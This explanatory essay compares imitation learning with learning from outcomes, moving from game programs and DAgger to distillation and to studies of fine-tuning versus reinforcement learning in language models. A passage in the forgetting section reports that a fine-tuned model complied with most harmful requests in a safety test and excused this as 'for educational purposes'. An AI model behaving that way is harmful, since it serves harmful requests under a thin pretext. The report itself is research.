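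An early version of Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006, and Bonanza won again in 2013. GPS Shogi won in 2009 and 2012, after its developers adopted a variant of the method. In the five years to 2013, no program with a conventional handmade evaluation function finished in the top five.

Much of the difference from Deep Thought probably comes from the data. Bonanza's training set had more than fifty times as many games, and the penalty on the weights limited overfitting. When Hoki and Kaneko removed that penalty, agreement with the training games kept rising while agreement with the test games fell after the 50th round. Deep Thought's tuning had no such penalty. But the two programs also played different games and used different features, so their results don't show how much each factor mattered.

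### KnightCap and learning chess from results

Learning from outcomes was harder in chess than in backgammon. *KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 1999) describes a chess program of the same name that used temporal-difference learning to correct the scores of the positions at the end of its searches, because the score of the current board came from those positions. Bonanza later used comparison in much the same way.

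KnightCap began with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else, and learned by playing people and programs on an internet chess server. In three days and 308 games its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95%. Like Samuel forty years earlier, Baxter and colleagues had to keep the program from learning from its opponents' blunders, so they ignored any improvement in KnightCap's position that followed an opponent's move it had not predicted.

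Two further experiments show that this success depended on the starting weights and the opponents. When every weight began at the value of a pawn, KnightCap started at a rating of about 1250 and had gained only 300 points after more than 1,000 games. When it began with the right piece values but played only against itself, it scored 11% against the version that had learned on the server, even after twice as many games. Chess has no dice, so a program that always picks its best move plays many nearly identical games against itself. On the server, stronger opponents kept steering KnightCap into positions it misjudged, so although it learned from results, better players partly chose the positions it learned from.

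KnightCap still lost heavily to faster programs that searched deeper. Fifteen years later, Hoki and Kaneko knew of no chess evaluation function, learned from results, that matched the best handmade ones. They also knew of no decent one for chess or related games made by fitting positions to wins and losses. Before large neural networks, expert moves were often a more useful signal than outcomes in chess and shogi, the reverse of Tesauro's result in backgammon.

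### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned first from human moves and then from the outcomes of games. According to *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), DeepMind first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on a Go server. The network chose the human player's move in 57% of test positions, and the researchers found that small gains in agreement led to large gains in playing strength. They then trained a copy further by policy gradient on games against its earlier versions, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

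AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves for its search to examine. It played better with suggestions from the weaker network, which was trained to imitate human moves, than with those from the stronger network, which was trained on results. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on results concentrates on a single best one. The finished program therefore used the weaker network to suggest moves. It also used a second network to estimate the chance of winning, and this one worked better when trained on the stronger network's games.

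In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took this as evidence that programs based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise. DeepMind (2017) attributed the result to the program's freedom from "the limits of human knowledge".

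DeepMind had also changed the design of the network, and found that this improved play considerably even without self-play, so the score of 100 to 0 doesn't clearly support either statement. A better test used two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other by self-play. The human-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in play within 24 hours. As in Tesauro's experiment, the player that won more games agreed less often with human moves.

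AlphaGo Zero still learned from something like expert moves. In each position, the network proposed moves and a search examined them, usually finding a better move than the network's first choice. According to DeepMind, training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search chose as well as the winner of the game. The search served as the expert, and because it relied on the network, it improved as the network did.

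### Can an imitator exceed its teacher?

A program that copied one expert perfectly would play exactly as well as that expert, mistakes included. Imitation can still produce a player stronger than its teachers. A program can exceed a fixed group of human teachers if they make different mistakes. AlphaGo Zero can exceed its teacher's earlier play because that teacher is its own search, which improves as the program trains.

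Suppose that half of all players find the right move in some position, 30% make one mistake and 20% make another. A policy trained on their games learns these shares. If it samples its moves in the same proportions, it errs half the time, just as the players do. If it always takes the most probable move, it is right every time, because this works like a vote among the players in which the right move gets more votes than either mistake. Programmers can set a temperature, τ, to get behavior between these extremes. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The right move has a probability of 0.66 at a temperature of 0.5 and more than 0.99 at 0.1.

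In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on records of online chess games and showed that they could outplay the people they learned from. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 when they chose their moves at a low temperature. Most of the improvement came from avoiding serious errors in a small number of positions. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. *Transcendence* attributes this to a lack of variety in the data, since a low temperature acts like a vote among the players and can remove only the mistakes on which they differ.

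Voting would not have corrected the backgammon opening. Nearly every expert slotted, so a lower temperature would only have made the imitator more likely to slot. The claim that imitation has a ceiling therefore holds only in a weaker form. Copying can filter out mistakes that teachers make separately, but not a mistake that nearly all of them share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds two other ways to exceed the individual teachers. A learner can follow whichever teacher is best in each kind of situation, or combine what different teachers know to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. The paper tested these ideas with simulated experts on questions of fact, so it is still unclear how much they add in a board game.

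Search can also make a program stronger than the players it imitates. Hoki and Kaneko retrained Bonanza's largest evaluation function on amateur games and played each version against the one trained on experts' games. The version trained on the weakest amateurs' games won 33% of its games, and those trained on the strongest amateurs' games won about 42%. The quality of the amateurs clearly mattered, but a beginner would not win a third of his games against a championship program. The retrained versions did better than that partly because they searched many moves ahead, which the amateurs could not do. They also started from weights that Bonanza had learned from expert games, so the experiment did not test learning from amateurs alone.

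Imitation can produce strong chess play without search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) took positions from 10 million human games, had the chess program Stockfish score the legal moves, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The network played the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess site Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs.

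The gap between the ratings is one reason to be wary of the word "grandmaster". In *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a forum discussion, one commenter conceded that the network might not deserve the label but thought it was surely the furthest anyone had got without search. Another doubted even that, citing the stronger networks of the open-source program Lc0. The result is impressive either way, but it doesn't show that a network can surpass the player it imitates. The network learned from Stockfish's judgements of positions taken from human games, and it remained weaker than Stockfish.

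A program that plays better than the people it learned from is unsuitable for some purposes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Maia networks, which are meant to play chess like people of a given level, for instance so that a training program can anticipate a learner's mistakes. Each of the nine networks learned from games by players in a different rating band, from 1100 to 1900. The networks predicted up to about 52% of human moves, compared with at most about 41% for versions of Stockfish, which would beat any of these players. Each network was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, because it had learned the errors typical of that level along with the good moves.

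## Errors in positions the expert never reached

Programmers measure how often a program agrees with the expert on positions from the expert's games, but once the program plays for itself, its choices determine which positions come next. A small mistake can take it to a position unlike any in the demonstrations. There it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away. Researchers call these compounding errors. Samuel's 1967 program could not have learned from its books how to recover from them, because it stayed on the masters' line of play throughout its training.

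### How a small mistake grows

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a car in a video game. A person drives the car around a track, and a program learns to predict the steering angle from the image on the screen. When the program steers the car itself, it soon drives off the road. Each time it steers slightly wrong, the car gets closer to the edge, and the program sees an image it hardly ever met in training. More training laps don't help, because the person stays near the middle of the road on all of them. The model isn't too simple, since a weighted sum of the pixels is good enough to drive this track, and it isn't overfitting, since it predicts the person's steering about as well on new images as on its training images.

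The demonstrations had the same gap in a second game, Super Mario Bros. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play it by imitating a planner that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator often ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because no demonstration showed how to get away.

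### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible cost of these errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a task has T steps, that a wrong choice costs at most 1 at each step, and that the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the positions the expert reaches. Until its first disagreement, the learner is in the same positions as the expert and loses nothing. Its chance of ever disagreeing is at most Tε, the sum of its chances at each step. After that it may lose 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in all. Therefore

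extra cost ≤ (chance of ever departing) × (largest loss afterwards) ≤ Tε × T = εT²

If mistakes had no effect on later positions, the expected cost would be only εT.

| Error rate ε | Steps T | Cost if mistakes don't spread, εT | Bound, εT² | Largest possible cost, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound equals the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. It exceeds that cost whenever ε is greater than 1/T.

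The bound covers the worst case, and the usual number of mistakes can be much lower. If the learner has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each of 100 steps and gets everything wrong from then on, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. In an example by Matti Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite, the expected number is about 29.

Some problems do reach the worst case. Janson's lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) give an example with a single fork at the start. The right branch earns 1 at every later step and the wrong branch earns nothing. The learner goes wrong at the fork with probability εT and agrees with the expert at every other position the expert reaches, so its error rate averaged over the expert's T steps is ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it takes the wrong branch every time. It has no training there and never gets back, so it loses all 99 points the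 expert would have earned, despite agreeing with the expert at 99% of the positions on the expert's path.

For many tasks, setting T to the full length of the task overstates the danger. Bagnell suggests reading T as how long a mistake continues to matter, which may be much shorter. A driver who drifts slightly to the left can correct this in a second or two, however long the journey.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's positions

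Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the missing demonstrations where the learner needs them. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program records each position and the expert's choice.
2. The learner trains on these records, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
3. The learner performs the task itself. In every position it reaches, the expert says what he would do, and the program records his answer but carries out the learner's choice.
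4. The program adds the answers to all the earlier records, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4, then keeps the version of the learner that does best in a separate test.

If the learner drifts toward the edge of the road, the next round of training includes the expert's steering at the edge. Keeping the old records prevents the learner from forgetting what it learned in the middle of the road. In early rounds, the expert can also take control at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the collection with positions a better one would never reach.

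Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images labelled with a person's steering. After five rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Extra laps did not improve ordinary behaviour cloning, and Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap.

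DAgger helped much less in a handwriting test, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In this test, a program read words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. That guess was only a small part of its input, which also included the image of the current letter, so a mistake did not take the program far from its training examples.

The better bound for DAgger is

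extra cost ≤ u × ε × T

Here ε is the error rate in the positions the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 3 instead of 100. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a chess player loses a queen for nothing, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The two bounds also use different error rates, and an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve across all the positions the learner reaches by its own mistakes than across the expert's familiar ones.

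The proof has further conditions. At least one policy must do well on the combined positions from all rounds. The training procedure must have the no-regret property, meaning its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee covers the best policy in the series, which need not be the last. Bagnell notes that the formal results apply only to linear predictors and some related methods, but that DAgger often works well outside them. Training the kart also took far fewer rounds than the theory suggests for a lap of 1,000 choices.

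DAgger requires more of the expert than a recording of his driving does. He has to be available throughout training, and he has to steer a kart that doesn't respond to his corrections. These demands are a bigger difficulty than the amount of steering, since behaviour cloning could use just as many laps. Twenty rounds of 1,000 images, at five images a second, take a little over an hour. The learner also has to be free to make mistakes. In the game, the kart goes back to the middle of the track after a fall, but a real car would need a safety driver or a simulator.

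### The case that behaviour cloning is enough

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic penalty without querying the expert further. Their conditions remove both factors of T from the derivation above.

One T is the largest loss after the learner departs from the expert's line. If the only reward is 1 for a win or a correct answer, the learner can lose at most 1, however long the task. The other T comes from bounding the chance of ever departing by the sum of the error rates on individual moves. Whole games provide direct evidence about that chance. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in a given position, and a policy would depart from his choices in one game out of ten. The probability that it matches him throughout 100 recorded games is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or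 about 1 in 38,000. A policy that matches him in all 100 games therefore very probably departs in fewer than one game in ten, regardless of how long the games are.

This calculation is for one policy, while training searches through many, some of which may fit the records by luck. It also leaves out experts who vary their choices. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the general result as

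D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner and the expert differ in the probabilities they give to whole games. The number of demonstrations is n, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The formula does not include T. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward is at most D below the expert's. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance of failure, D is at most 0.06.

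The logarithmic loss also rules out the learner in Janson's example. That learner looks 99% correct when scored by counting mistakes. But if it always takes the wrong branch, it gives the expert's first choice zero probability, so its loss is infinite.

The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. It also assumes that the range of policies the learner can choose from does not grow with T, which is reasonable if the learner uses the same weights at every step but not if it has a separate network for each step. Finally, the total reward must stay within fixed limits. If the learner can lose 1 unit of reward at every step, the penalty grows with T again, but in proportion to T rather than T².

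Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, without further assumptions, methods that consult the expert during training cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) calls this surprising, because earlier analyses had favoured interactive methods such as DAgger. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments, which included Atari games, the learner's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

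This is consistent with the kart results. That learner was a weighted sum of the pixels in a very small image. It could drive the track, but there is no reason to think it could reproduce a person's steering exactly. It also chose steering angles on a continuous scale, whereas a chess player or a language model chooses from a list.

### When exact imitation is impossible

Rohatgi and colleagues, who also included Foster and Block, found that when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, the error can grow with length again, even with the logarithmic loss. Suppose the best policy available to the learner has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the expert. In an unfavourable problem, training may choose a policy whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps, T. Ignoring constants, that distance is 0.1 for 100 steps, and for 1,000 steps the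 learner may do no better than if it had learned nothing.

A statistical method can avoid this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid the growth. This includes the objectives used in interactive imitation, so consulting the expert doesn't always solve the problem.

Often the learner can't copy the expert exactly. A language model may be too small to represent the text it learns from, or the expert may see something the learner can't. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this can happen even when a person recorded the demonstrations by remote control on a robot of the same make and model. Neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove the resulting error.

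The problem can be worse for robots, whose movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away on their own. A learner can copy an expert's chess move exactly, but its copy of a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. The demonstrations may also fit two different systems, and the correction that steadies one may destabilise the other. In the paper's simulation, a cloned policy eventually did worse than a controller that did nothing.

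The proof covers imitators whose actions change smoothly with the position and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every position. It does not cover two techniques popular in robotics: action chunking, in which the robot commits to several movements before it looks again, and diffusion policies, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions. Both reduced the error in the simulation. Behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

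In games with several players, an opponent can also take the learner to unfamiliar positions by playing differently from the recorded experts. *Learning Equilibria from Data* finds that consulting the experts consistently outperforms behaviour cloning when the recordings cover such positions poorly.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that includes robot learning, reflects the more qualified view that has emerged from this work. It recommends tracing imitation's failures to data coverage, action chunk length, training choices and changes in conditions after training, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. It also warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee success, so developers need to watch the robot attempt the whole task.

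### On-policy distillation

A language model's expert can be another language model, which removes most of the human work from a method like DAgger. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a larger one, gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The positions come from the student's choices, so the student gets feedback on the mistakes it makes. The teacher can also supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more information than a single recommended token.

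A common loss for this is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. At one position it is

sum over tokens v of π_student(v) · log[π_student(v) / π_teacher(v)]

and the full loss adds this up over the positions in an answer and averages it over answers the student has written. It is zero where the two models agree exactly.

Suppose the student reaches the fourth line of a solution and gives a probability of 0.6 to dropping a minus sign and 0.4 to keeping it. The teacher gives 0.01 and 0.99. The loss at this token is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.1. On the sound lines before and after it, where the two models give similar probabilities, the loss is close to zero. A reward for the final answer would penalise all these lines equally. If the teacher gives a high probability to going back and correcting the slip once it has been made, the student can learn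 that too.

The reverse KL and the behaviour-cloning loss penalise different errors when a student can't match its teacher. Behaviour cloning on the teacher's answers penalises the student heavily for giving almost no probability to something the teacher wrote. The reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so the penalty is small if the student leaves out one of several good approaches, but large if it favours a token to which the teacher gives very little probability.

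The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained on answers written by a teacher. The table gives the scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Training | Average score (%) | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) | GPU-hours |
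|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 90.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with about a tenth of the computing time. It also scored 1.4 to 10 points higher on the five other tests. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* emphasises that only distillation increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, though, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one more problem solved.

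The teachers were larger Qwen3 models that had themselves gone through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, so some of what the student learned from their probabilities originally came from outcomes. The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to train the teachers. The comparison is good evidence that a developer who already has a strong model can pass on its abilities with little compute, but a developer training its strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher.

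On-policy distillation takes extra compute because the student has to generate long answers before the teacher can assess them. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) compares training on complete answers of up to 16,384 tokens with training on only their opening parts, which takes less compute.

A variant called on-policy self-distillation needs no larger teacher. The same model serves as both student and teacher, but the teacher copy also sees a correct worked solution. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this matched GRPO's reasoning performance in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps. It requires worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the answer.

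## Language models trained on demonstrations and on outcomes

There are two ways to train a language model on a mathematics problem with a worked solution. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the written solution, which is a form of behaviour cloning, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses only the final answer, to check the model's own attempts. Since 2025, researchers have compared the two methods on problems unlike those in training. They disagree mainly about what kind of written solutions, and how many, a fair comparison requires.

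### Changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions such as "north" in training, and with "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always includes the current rule.

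The researchers first fine-tuned every model on the original rule, then added either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning, with equal amounts of computing. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
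| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved results on all four tests, and further fine-tuning worsened them. In the card game, the gain from reinforcement learning was small, and the model still failed about 85% of the hands. The gains were larger when only the appearance of the task changed. After training on routes in New York, reinforcement learning raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

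Part of the gain came from practice at correcting mistakes. After each wrong answer, a checker added a message to the prompt and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved the card score under the changed rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

Reinforcement learning also depended on demonstrations. Without the initial fine-tuning, every run on the card game failed, because the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker could not score. But when Chu and colleagues started from a heavily fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the changed rule.

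### What the fine-tuned models had learned

A navigation score of 1.3% is suspiciously low, since guessing among the permitted directions would do better. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this kind of collapse and tested what caused it, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

After fine-tuning on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with an expert's move, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of similar puzzles when the moves had their usual names, but none when the prompt renamed "up", "down", "left" and "right" as numbers or letters. It solved 93% in a further test, where the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones. The model could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the instructions about names because those instructions had never varied in training.

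Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example, which raised success with unfamiliar names from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, training on varied card values raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in the original study, success rose only from 6% to 7%, because the model had seen no values above 10 in training. On this test, demonstrations that included written reasoning raised success to 86%, and combining them with varied card values raised it to 89%. Reinforcement learning reached 80%.

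Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, scoring 89% with the combination and 76% with reinforcement learning. With five cards instead of four, however, the reinforcement-learning version scored higher, at 37% to 23%.

These results show that fine-tuning can carry over to changed rules, but not that demonstrations can replace outcomes, because the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained by reinforcement learning on each task, and they kept only its correct answers. Also, the "reinforcement learning" baseline in the Sokoban comparison didn't learn from outcomes, because it was rewarded for matching the expert's next move.

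### Longer training and more solutions

Fine-tuning can look less effective than it is when training is short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but gained little on other tests, as earlier studies had reported. After eight passes, it had improved on most of the other tests too.

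| Test | Before training | After 20 steps | After 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

The model's answers grew much longer during the dip, then became shorter as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues think it picked up the length of the demonstrations before it learned to reason usefully. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never got past this stage. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check them, until it ran out of tokens.

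The content of the demonstrations made a large difference. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on four datasets of about the same size and tested it on the 2024 AIME, where it had scored 14.7% before training.

| Demonstrations | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Short solutions written by people | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-32B's final write-ups only | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a number puzzle | 41.7 |
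| Qwen3-32B's reasoning and write-ups | 66.0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same problems and final solutions, so the 49-point difference comes from the exploratory reasoning, with its false starts and checks. Even training on reasoning about a simple number puzzle helped more than training on polished solutions to varied mathematics problems.

GRPO reached at most 19.7% on the AIME when trained on the same problems with the same number of updates. Ren and colleagues point out that this isn't a fair ranking of the two methods, because their comparison did not match total compute and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. The fine-tuned model also learned from a stronger teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts.

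The number of solutions per problem also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons often give the fine-tuned model one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses many attempts. Their reinforcement-learning run on Qwen2.5-7B generated eight attempts each time it used a problem, and it raised the average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse on these tests.

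The researchers then fine-tuned on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions nearly matched reinforcement learning. Adding some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers made the results equal, perhaps because many of these attempts contained sound intermediate steps. The best dataset of this size took 90% of its solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and fine-tuning on it produced a better average than reinforcement learning.

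Most of the solutions in that winning dataset came from a model already improved by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can transfer what was discovered through outcome training, and that the imitator can improve on it slightly, but not that imitation alone would have led to the same discoveries.

Answer format may also account for some of the measured transfer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score at least 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the fine-tuned model was giving answers in a form that the scoring program could not parse. It may still have been able to answer many of the questions correctly.

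### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at things it could already do. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated abilities. When reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had usually harmed the unrelated abilities less. The amount of harm depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model.

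A question with two acceptable answers shows why the methods might differ. Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.3, answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. The always-correct policy closest to the original keeps the ratio between A and B, giving them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its reverse KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If the demonstrations contain only B, fine-tuning pushes the model toward always giving B, which has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Reinforcement learning makes correct answers that the model already gives more likely. Even if the model ended up always giving A, the divergence would be only about 1.20.

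Under this explanation, fine-tuning doesn't have to cause forgetting. In a small image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed labels that were correct and as close as possible to the original model's answers. A model fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing demonstrations that resemble what the model would have written can therefore help. This may be one reason Hou and colleagues got better transfer from a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning than from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

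Lin and colleagues tried to directly keep the fine-tuned model near its starting point. This helped the model follow changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did, and it sometimes weakened performance on the original task.

A model can recover its scores on ordinary tests and still be worse in other ways. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model complied with 53.7% of harmful requests in a safety test, up from 20.0% before fine-tuning. Training on the same mathematics demonstrations without the long reasoning raised compliance only to 23.3%. The model trained with the long reasoning often began with a warning, then justified answering as "for educational purposes".

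### Distillation and new abilities

A developer can train a strong small model by reinforcement learning or by distillation, which means fine-tuning it to imitate a larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions produced while training its much larger model.

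| Test | Direct reinforcement learning (%) | Distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test and took less compute, provided that the larger model already existed. As with Qwen3's on-policy distillation, the student benefited from its teacher's outcome training. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites the success of distillation in relatively small models, but cautions that weaker transfer to new tasks may still limit distillation.

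The success of distillation raises the question of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once.

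Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Its average success rate on one attempt is 16%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training might raise the first probability to 90% and reduce the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt would then be 45%, but the model would solve only the first problem, even with 256 attempts at each.

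Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained on outcomes did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with many attempts. Distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not. The narrowing matches the risk analysed in *F-GRPO* that training on common solutions takes probability away from rare ones.

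Two replies from 2025 weaken the conclusion in different ways. In the first, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argued that a base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts with both a correct answer and correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems, even with many attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on that model's accuracy.

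The other reply, *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, was about the amount of training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some of these tasks where the original failed on every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest.

Yue and colleagues' finding describes the training runs they examined better than reinforcement learning in general. No finite number of failures can show that a model's chance of success was exactly zero. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in two, the training has strictly speaking made an existing ability more reliable, but a user would reasonably call it a new ability.

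### When checking is easier than producing

Reinforcement learning beats direct training on the same data, which is somewhat puzzling. Suppose people have compared pairs of summaries and marked the better one in each. A developer can train the language model directly to raise the probability of the better summaries relative to the worse ones. He can also train a reward model on the comparisons and use it to score new summaries that the language model writes. The second method adds no human judgements, and the reward model may lose some of the information in the comparisons.

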